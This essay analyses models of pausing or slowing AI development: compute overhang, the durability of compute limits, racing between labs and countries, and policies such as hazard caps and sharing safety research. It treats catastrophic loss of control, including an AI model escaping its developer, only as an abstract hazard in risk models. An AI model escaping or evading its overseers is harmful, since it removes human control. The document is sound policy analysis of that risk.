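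Progress in methods is harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found faster progress than earlier work but was broadly consistent with it.

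Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency from better methods and call the result effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold and methods become ten times as efficient, effective compute grows 50-fold in a normal year. The next table uses these rates, with 2.5-fold growth in the stock of chips, to estimate how much effective compute would be available after a one-year pause.

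| What stops for a year | Growth in chips | Progress in methods | Effective compute at the end | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | 2.5-fold | Tenfold | 25-fold | About 10 months |
| All capability research | 2.5-fold | None | 2.5-fold | About 3 months |
| All capability research and chip production | None | None | No change | None |

Across Epoch AI's range for methods, the equivalent is 8 to 10 months in the first row and 2 to 5 months in the second. A year-long limit on only the largest runs could therefore delay progress by a few months. But the first row is close to an upper bound, because developers still need time to carry out the larger runs, and progress in methods would probably slow without them.

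How much a pause would slow progress in AI methods depends on where the measured progress comes from. Epoch AI thinks much of it reflects better training data, which companies could keep producing during a pause. Some methods also save more computing power in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few old methods at a larger scale, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. A pause on large runs would stop that part of the progress, but developers could recover it when they scaled up again.

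In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model, investment in computing power also drives progress in methods, so when compute grows more slowly, methods improve more slowly too. On this view, a large algorithmic overhang can develop only if researchers keep getting more computing power for experiments, so halting all capability research would leave a much smaller overhang than limiting the largest training runs.

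Companies may also find ways to run existing models with less computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, after allowing for cheaper chips and competition. With 2.5 times as many chips, companies could run about 7.5 times as many copies of the same model after a year. State hazard during a pause could grow with the number of copies in use. Gan's equations would leave out this increase because they make state hazard depend only on capability.

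### Whether chip investment would continue

All of these estimates assume that companies keep buying chips while they cannot train stronger models. That is fairly plausible for a one-year pause. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so much of the computing power due to arrive during the pause would already be under construction. Companies could also use new chips to serve customers.

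A longer pause would probably reduce investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will expand computing power in steps and use the returns from each new product to decide on the next step. Investors would lack that evidence during a pause. Companies may also have little spare cash to keep building. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If investors lost confidence in future AI products, these companies could find it harder to finance the difference.

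The opposite response is also possible. Gan warns that a developer allowed to use only a small share of its computing power for capability research might buy more chips to regain its former speed. His model leaves out both responses and keeps the growth rate of computing power the same under every policy.

There is little historical evidence for a large overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and unusually fast growth followed. It found only one, the land speed record. Record attempts stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and major progress did not resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

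Even this case differs from AI. Record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers continued as before when the attempts stopped. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause would reduce the incentive to improve them. The search also found that governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. Similar rules after an AI pause would slow the catch-up. However, many of the graphs had no clear trend, and few of the technologies had been suddenly halted by outside causes, so the lack of examples is only moderate evidence against an overhang.

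### How long a limit on training compute lasts

If a limit on training compute stays in force, there is no sudden release, but better methods gradually weaken it. Suppose that a government sets the limit at 1/M of the computing power needed to train a dangerous system with today's methods. If methods reduce that requirement by a factor of a each year, the limit prevents such a system for

ln M / ln a years.

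| Yearly fall in the compute required | Limit set 100 times too low for a dangerous system | Limit set 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The last rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its author tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. He then averaged the results across levels, weighting each level by his own judgment. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors halting the development of advanced AI.

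The 60-fold rate may be too high for predicting when someone could train a dangerous new system under a limit, because it measures progress in reproducing existing capabilities with less compute. Developers can do this through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If the limit keeps everyone from building a stronger model, developers won't have one to distill. However, Epoch AI notes that some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

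A government could keep the limit on training compute equally strict by lowering it as methods improve. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would have to cut the limit by 90% each year. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller training runs, which more people could carry out as the stock of chips grew.

Eventually, people might be able to train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. *Pause For Thought* treats this as the main reason even a total stop would be temporary. Its author tried an online forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity, or runaway AI progress, in 2040. Even with severe limits on everyone's computing power, the predicted date was no later than 2070. Bostrom worries about a pause that lasts until dangerous models, or even superintelligence, can run on consumer hardware, because no government could then control their use. If a shorter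 pause ended while such systems still needed large data centers, governments would have far fewer sites to inspect.

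## When one developer slows and its competitors do not

A developer that slows down alone becomes less likely to lead the market, and its competitors may then either relax or hurry to take its place. In some models of this situation, every developer adds to the danger, while in others only the most advanced one does.

### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad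 for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full precautions if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. The table applies the model's formulas to a case with μ = 2 and e = 1.

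| Number of teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds risk here because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams can also lower the risk when μ is high and teams know only their own capability.

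If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. The same payoffs show what happens if one of two teams publicly commits to being more careful:

| Commitment | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 70% |
| Leader raises its precautions to 0.5 | Follower, with precautions just under 0.2 | 80% |
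| Leader takes full precautions | Follower, with precautions just under 0.7 | 30% |
| Follower takes full precautions | Leader, also with full precautions | 0% |

Moderate restraint by the leader lets a more reckless follower win the race. Extreme restraint lowers the risk even though the leader loses, because the follower no longer has to take large risks to win. A commitment by the follower is safest because it removes the pressure on the leader.

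Developers that are behind may be the least willing to make such a commitment. In the laboratory game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's caution could influence the other's. The game was a simplified race, and companies may behave differently.

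### When two firms can both hold back

In Armstrong and his coauthors' model, each team chooses its precautions once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed, whatever the firms do. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached. It would permanently end both firms' profits, which is the only loss the firms consider.

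A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. In an invented example, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 30 percent and lowers its rival's by about 22 percent. Safety research moves at half of top speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever the leading firm's capability is above the safe level.

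A firm that races instead of keeping to the safe pace gains an extra half-year of progress each year. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (30 − 22), or 4 percentage points a year. If only one races, its profits grow faster by 0.5 × 30, or 15 points. The outcome depends on how the hazard rate compares with these two numbers:

- Below 4 percent a year, racing is more profitable even when both firms do it, and they cannot sustain the safe pace.
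- Between 4 and 15 percent, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, and they can sustain it. They can also get stuck in a race, because neither gains by slowing down if the other never will.
- Above 15 percent, endless racing is no longer stable. A firm with a lead profits from slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because developers then gain less from racing. If safety research moved at 90 percent of top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 3 percent.

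Only the more advanced firm's position affects the hazard in this model. Suppose the leader is at the safe level, half a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival, and the hazard rate above that level is 10 percent a year. If the leader slows to the safe pace, the rival needs a year to catch up, and the world avoids a year of that hazard. The hazard is only postponed if the rival then keeps racing, but it never arises if the rival slows too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader facing a rival that keeps racing would earn about 1.5 percent less by slowing until the rival caught up than by racing throughout.

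A follower that slows down does not reduce the hazard, because the leader is still ahead, and it may even discourage the leader from waiting. In the cooperative outcome, the follower races until it catches up, and then both firms keep to the safe pace. But the leader will not wait if safety research is too far behind, because it would give up too much growth and still be exposed to disaster.

Cooperation is harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and releasing it, and assume that a rival learns of the system only on release. A firm can then race unseen during the delay and keep its lead even if its rival starts racing after finding out. In the invented example, firms can sustain the safe pace with delays of up to about 18 months if the hazard rate is 5 percent a year, and up to about nine and a half years if it is 10 percent. Above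 15 percent, they can sustain it with any delay. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems could shorten the time before rivals find out. However, the model assumes that systems are harmless until release, and the break-in at Hugging Face contradicts this.

### When only new advances are dangerous

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that all the danger comes from advancing the frontier and that a firm that stops can never restart. In this model, if one of two equally advanced firms stops and the other continues, the hazard rate does not change, so stopping reduces the danger only if it leads the other firm to stop too.

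When firms see each other's decisions immediately, one firm can persuade its rival to stop by stopping first. Each firm compares the hazard rate with the percentage gain in profits from advancing alone. Once the hazard rate is higher, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too. Both firms know this, so neither goes beyond that point. If news of a stop travels slowly, each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and both go further. With very long delays, they may keep racing until a disaster occurs.

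The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster, and if it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. In the moderate case, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

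These results do not contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information adds risk. In their model, teams learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, so the information makes them compete harder. The two firms here instead learn whether a rival has stopped, and they can still respond.

### More firms and more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

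When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they race to build AGI even though each expects to lose more than it gains from AGI. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms spend some of them on precautions.

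According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be credible because each firm is otherwise tempted to speed up again. The economists also say a government project that puts safety first might help by encouraging private competitors to be more careful.

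### Three labs in Gan's model

To estimate how strong the temptation to race might be, Gan puts three identical labs into the takeoff model, where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps safety research at 5 percent. Each accounts for a third of the industry's cumulative hazard, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

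If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth 3B. A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (3B × p + B),

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, T is the month in which the lab finishes the takeoff, and p is its chance of winning the prize. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

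Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month sooner. Receiving its payoff earlier is worth 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also rises by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which adds 0.05B to an expected 2B, a gain of 2.5 percent. Against this total of 2.75 percent, the lab sets the extra danger. If V is the hazard that would be added if all three labs finished a month sooner, one lab's haste adds only V/3. It therefore keeps speeding up until

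V/3 = 2.75%, or V = 8.25%.

Under a common rule, all the labs speed up or slow down together, so none gains on the others. The rule that maximizes their joint profits sets V equal to the discount rate, 0.25 percent. So a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would be 33 times as useful for safety as the common rule requires.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
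|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an input, because Gan chose the reward for a head start so that three labs would race at exactly the speed already assumed. The model therefore cannot show that competition causes a 75 percent risk. The 69-month takeoff also depends on computing power continuing to double every six months. By the end, each lab would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, so even 0.06 percent of that computing power would be more than three times what a racing lab used for capability research in its first month.

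The labs race this fast only because they both gain a reward for arriving first and ignore some of the hazard from their own work. If arriving first earned no reward, they would use 0.33 percent of their computing power for capability research. If they still competed for the prize but counted all the hazard from their own work, they would use 3.1 percent, and the risk would be 33 percent.

The effect of adding labs depends on whether each new lab increases the total hazard at a given speed. In the table, the total stays fixed and is split among the labs, so each lab ignores more of the danger it creates as their number grows. If each new lab instead adds its own full share of hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each lab added, up to the five that Gan tests.

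### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one of the three labs at a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three labs slow | Share of the full reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
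| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction comes directly from the restrained lab. If that lab limited itself to 0.06 percent while its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown removes the other 4 points.

The rivals slow down because the contest has become easier. With the restrained lab very unlikely to win, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half. Finishing a month sooner then improves its expected payoff by about 2.3 percent through the prize, down from 2.5 percent. When the restraint is slight, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the ordinary business and speed up if it is worth less. At exactly three times, the ratio Gan uses, very slight restraint has almost no effect on them.

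One lab's share of the reduction looks small partly because probability is not proportional to cumulative hazard. Restraint to 0.06 percent achieves only 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in probability but about 40 percent of its reduction in cumulative hazard.

Without enforcement, the three labs would not keep a voluntary promise to follow the common rule. At that pace, a lab that finished a month sooner would gain 2.75 percent and face less than 0.1 percent in added danger. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies joined in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. More safety research would still help, though the labs would use some of the added safety to go faster. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk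 only to 54 percent, because the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

Labs would slow down voluntarily if each immediately published everything it learned about capability, because research would then give no lab a lead and each would weigh all the danger its discoveries added. In practice, labs would be tempted to keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

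### A full-speed risk of 25 percent

When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if V is at least 1.7 percent. That is about seven times the common rule's threshold, compared with 33 times at the original, higher risk. The common rule reduces the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points originally.

Gan does not repeat the calculation for one restrained lab at this lower level of risk, but the direct effect follows from the model's equations. If one lab slows to the new common-rule share of 0.72 percent and its rivals do not react, the risk falls from 25 to about 18.5 percent. This is a smaller drop in percentage points than at the higher risk, but it is a larger share of the reduction a common rule achieves, at 31 percent compared with 20 percent by the same calculation.

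These results assume a much weaker contest. To keep the labs racing at 50 percent, Gan has to reduce the reward for arriving early, so that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12. Customers have no obvious reason to care less about which lab is ahead just because AI is less dangerous. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the labs would race faster than 50 percent even with no reward for being first.

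### Whether restraint lowers total risk

The models give different answers mainly because they differ about which developers create danger.

| Model | Source of danger | Effect of one developer's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Every lab's own takeoff | Lowers risk even if rivals do not respond |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with a safe level | The most advanced firm | Leader's restraint postpones danger, or removes it if the rival responds; follower's restraint has no direct effect |
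| Fudenberg and Koh, with danger only from advances | Each advance of the frontier | No effect between level firms unless the rival also stops |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's lack of precautions | Follower's restraint lowers risk; leader's restraint can raise or lower it |

If the main danger is that some lab loses control of its own system, Gan's assumption is more realistic, because a model can also escape from a company slightly behind the leader. A lab far behind would contribute much less than an equal share of the risk. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, the race for first place matters more, and a leader that slows down may only change who builds it.

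Gan's calculation of one lab's restraint and the two-firm models both omit what followers learn from the leader, so they understate the value of a leader's restraint when competitors depend on copying its discoveries.

### When the more careful developer slows

The labs in Gan's model are equally dangerous, but in reality the developer most willing to slow down may also be the most careful. Anthropic raises this possibility in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping those risks acceptably low whatever other developers did. In the version adopted in early 2026, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. When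 it announced the change, Anthropic added that some safeguards, such as protecting models from misuse by governments, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

A hypothetical variation on Gan's figures shows when this argument holds. Three labs have a combined cumulative hazard of 1.386, or a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and the careful lab contributes 0.2 of that hazard. If it stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 69 percent. Total risk rises only if its absence raises the other two labs' combined hazard by more than about 17 percent, for example because they no longer benefit from its safety research. If all three labs were equally dangerous, that threshold would be 50 percent.

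The argument is stronger if only the first system matters. Suppose the careful lab's AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries a 50 percent risk, and that pausing cuts the careful lab's chance of finishing first from 60 to 30 percent. The pause would then raise the overall risk from 32 to 41 percent. Even if it made the careful lab's own AI perfectly safe, the overall risk would be 35 percent, which is higher than without the pause.

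Any developer that considers itself the most careful can use this reasoning to justify continuing, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in accepting it. If several labs reason this way, they will all keep racing, although at most one of them can be the safest. A decision not to slow down can also influence competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, raises the concern that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about what it can do alone than to make promises it would not keep.

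## When the leading country pauses and its rival does not

A government can slow every developer in its own country at once, which removes the race among them, but it cannot bind developers abroad. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a rival country to the takeoff model to find out how long a leading country can pause before the rival catches up, and whether the pause lowers the worldwide risk of catastrophe, defined as a loss of control over AI or a similarly severe failure in either country.

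### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The follower in this model starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. Part of its progress comes from its own research. The rest comes from diffusion, meaning that it absorbs ideas the leader has already worked out. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G and the follower's own research adds a per month, the follower moves at a speed of

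a + δG.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is 6 units and the follower is advancing by 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Catching up takes the follower 12 months, twice as long as the original lead of six months, because it slows down as the gap narrows. The leader is no longer producing ideas, so the follower has fewer left to absorb. It closes the first half of the gap in 3.8 months, by which time its speed has fallen to 0.6 units a month. The second half takes another 8.2 months, and by the end its speed is 0.2 units a month.

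The general formula follows from the same reasoning. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, which gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The gap reaches zero after (1/δ) × ln(1 + u) months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

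catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

Without diffusion the ratio is 1, and in the example, where u is 4, it is 2.

Gan has no direct measurement of diffusion and estimates it from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the US lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, a six-month lead 80 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent. In the full simulation, where both countries' computing power keeps growing, the six-month lead implies 81 percent. The follower's own research is then equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power.

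### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down instead of stopping keeps producing ideas for the follower to absorb. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves toward

(v − a)/δ.

The leader stays ahead if v is at least as large as a, the speed of the follower's own research. If v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes the takeoff first. Diffusion does not affect this threshold because it shrinks to zero as the gap between the two countries closes.

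In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match that pace by spending 0.86 percent of its computing power (0.5 × 0.131²) on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader spends 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The common rule for three labs sets the share at 0.06 percent, and a country that followed it while its rival raced would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

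Even a leader that stays ahead throughout can lose most of the time it has available for a pause. If it devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research, the time its rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to a low of 4.5. If a dangerous fault appeared at that point, the leader could halt for only that long before losing its lead.

### Global risk when the rival races

To estimate global risk, Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and that it poses no danger until its AI fully automates software engineering. He also assumes that all danger ends when either country completes the takeoff. The last column of the table shows the results without that final assumption, when both countries complete their takeoffs.

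| Leading country's policy | Global risk | Catastrophe starts in leading country | Catastrophe starts in follower | Global risk if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
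| 25% to safety at customers' expense, no delay | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Cap on the monthly hazard rate | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

A one-year pause devoted to safety lowers global risk from 80 to 29 percent and is about the longest pause that keeps the leader ahead. The same pause leaves a 20 percent risk in the single-developer model, so the racing follower adds only about 9 points. The follower spends the pause catching up with the leader's comparatively weak system, which it matches in month 12. The leader then restarts with four times its original computing power and finishes about 11 months later. The follower soon falls behind again because it has so little research capacity.

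If the leader uses the freed computing power to serve customers, it loses just as much of its lead, but global risk falls only to 71 percent. Shifting computing power from serving customers to additional safety research lowers risk further, to 57 percent, without reducing the lead.

Delay beyond a certain point increases global risk. If the leader devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety, cutting the share for capability research from 5 to 0.85 percent stretches its takeoff to 47 months and raises global risk from 41 to 67 percent. The leader's own program then accounts for 4 points of the total and the follower's for 64. If the safety share stays at its usual 5 percent, the best constant share for capability research is about 2.5 percent, which gives a global risk of 57 percent. The higher safety share therefore matters more than the exact amount of slowing.

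These figures also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes 36 months at full speed, global risk is 87 percent in a race. The best pause by the leader alone then starts near month 15, lasts just under 12 months and lowers that risk to 49 percent.

### Rules that protect the leader and endanger the world

In the single-developer model, the cap on the monthly hazard rate and the lag on research models lowered risk to 65 and 68 percent, respectively, so they look helpful to a government that considers only its own developers. When the rival is racing, they raise global risk from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent, respectively.

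The world is safe only if both countries' programs are. At full speed, the leader's program has a 25 percent chance of being safe, and the risk from the follower's program lowers the world's chance by a fifth, to 20 percent. Under the cap, the leader's program has a 35 percent chance, but the follower's lowers the world's chance by roughly nine-tenths, to about 3 percent. Under the lag, the follower's program lowers the world's chance by about three-fifths.

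Both rules add about a year to the leader's takeoff, mostly near the end. The leader therefore spends many months close to the top of the capability range while its ideas keep spreading. Those ideas help the follower reach nearly the same level, with much less safety knowledge and no limit on its hazard. Under the cap, the follower at one point is only 1.5 months from catching the halted leader, whereas the gap never falls below 9.9 months when the leader runs at full speed. An early pause also lets the follower catch up, but at the bottom of the capability range.

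The AI Futures Project, which proposed both rules, anticipated part of this problem. It generally prefers delay late in the takeoff, but it allows that spending more time at lower capability might be better if rivals can easily steal the leader's models or train on their outputs. It also warns that the wider effects of a company's work are hard to capture in short-sighted risk assessments. For example, an assessor could correctly report that a company had stayed below its monthly limit even though its discoveries were making a foreign program far more dangerous.

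Gan's result depends on a follower that learns quickly from the leader, takes fewer precautions and does not respond to the leader's restraint, so it does not show that every cap on hazard would backfire in this way. A government could also combine a cap with protection for its developers' secrets, which would make the follower catch up more slowly.

### If the rival's danger continues

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI for a defensive intervention, but the model includes no mechanism for this. The winner would have to stop the other country's program, make it safe or protect the world from its failures. The assumption also applies if the follower finishes first, so the less careful country would then have to provide the protection.

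If both takeoffs instead run to completion, the 12-month pause for safety reduces global risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe still grows by a large proportion, from about 1 to about 6 percent. The pause protects the leader's program well, but after the leader finishes, the follower continues through the most dangerous part of the range with safety learning at half the usual rate.

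This change also reverses the ranking of policies. If the first program to finish ends the danger, the risk is 29 percent with the one-year pause and 67 percent with the 47-month takeoff. If both programs run to completion, the risk is 94 percent with the pause and still 67 percent with the long takeoff. The long takeoff's risk is the same under both assumptions because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. It is safer than the pause in the second case because the leader supplies new ideas more slowly, which gives the follower more time to accumulate safety knowledge. A government choosing between a short pause and a very slow takeoff would therefore need to know what it could do about the rival's program after finishing its own.

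A leader may reduce the follower's danger by sharing what it learns about safety. The next table gives global risk for two versions of this sharing, still assuming both takeoffs run to completion.

| Leading country's policy | Follower learns about safety at half the usual rate | Follower learns at the full usual rate | Follower learns at half the usual rate and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
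|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause for safety | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% to capability research, 25% to safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Sharing alone or the pause alone lowers the risk from 99 to 94 percent, but the two together lower it to 47 percent. A leader at full speed has relatively little safety knowledge to share, and adopting half of it only brings the follower up to the usual rate of learning. During the pause, the leader learns more than twice as fast, so the follower has much more to adopt.

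The follower would have to use the shared safety results, which might require applying them to systems of a different design. Sharing could also advance the follower's capabilities, since published safety work would probably contain some ideas that improve them. Gan's sharing scenario assumes that sharing leaves the follower's progress in capability unchanged.

### Slowing the rival or the spread of ideas

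The leader can gain time for a pause by restricting the follower's computing power, which slows the follower's own research, or by keeping its own methods secret, which slows diffusion. Gan's formula implies that the more effective measure depends on the lead and the catch-up time. A small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time in proportion to the lead. The same percentage cut in diffusion lengthens it in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lead.

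With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the follower's research and diffusion contribute equally to its progress, and cutting either by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the lead. With a four-month lead, a 10 percent cut adds about 0.4 months if it applies to research and about 0.9 if it applies to diffusion. With an eight-month lead, it adds about 0.9 months for research and about 0.4 for diffusion. Secrecy therefore has the greater effect when the follower stays close mainly by copying.

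Gan also simulates larger changes, assuming that the danger ends as soon as either country finishes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a simplified version of chip restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, global risk falls from 29 percent to about 28 percent with slower research growth and 25 percent with slower diffusion. If the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, risk falls to 24 and 18 percent, so most of the benefit comes from using the extra time to pause. The simulations do not account for the cost of these measures or whether a government could achieve them.

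Stronger security could matter even more than these numbers imply, because Gan's equations assume that ideas spread at a steady rate and that nobody steals a finished system. The AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from able to protect their models from a foreign state. If so, China might steal a superhuman system almost immediately after a US company raced to build it. Slowing down while improving security could then give the United States a larger lead in superhuman AI than racing would.

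In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also urges democracies to protect their advantage in computing power and avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up. Anthropic wants democracies to lead in developing and deploying AI, and protecting their lead serves that aim directly. In Gan's simulations, however, protecting a lead lowers catastrophe risk mainly when the leader uses the extra lead to pause longer.

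### When the rival responds

In Gan's model, the follower races the same way whatever the leader does. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets both countries choose how careful to be. It extends the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the team with the highest capability minus precautions always wins. In the extended model, that team is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on how decisive the race is.

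A country gains little by cutting precautions when the outcome of a race is largely a matter of luck, but the temptation is much greater when even a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous for this reason. They suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers grow more certain about how to build the technology, as happened during work on the first atomic bomb.

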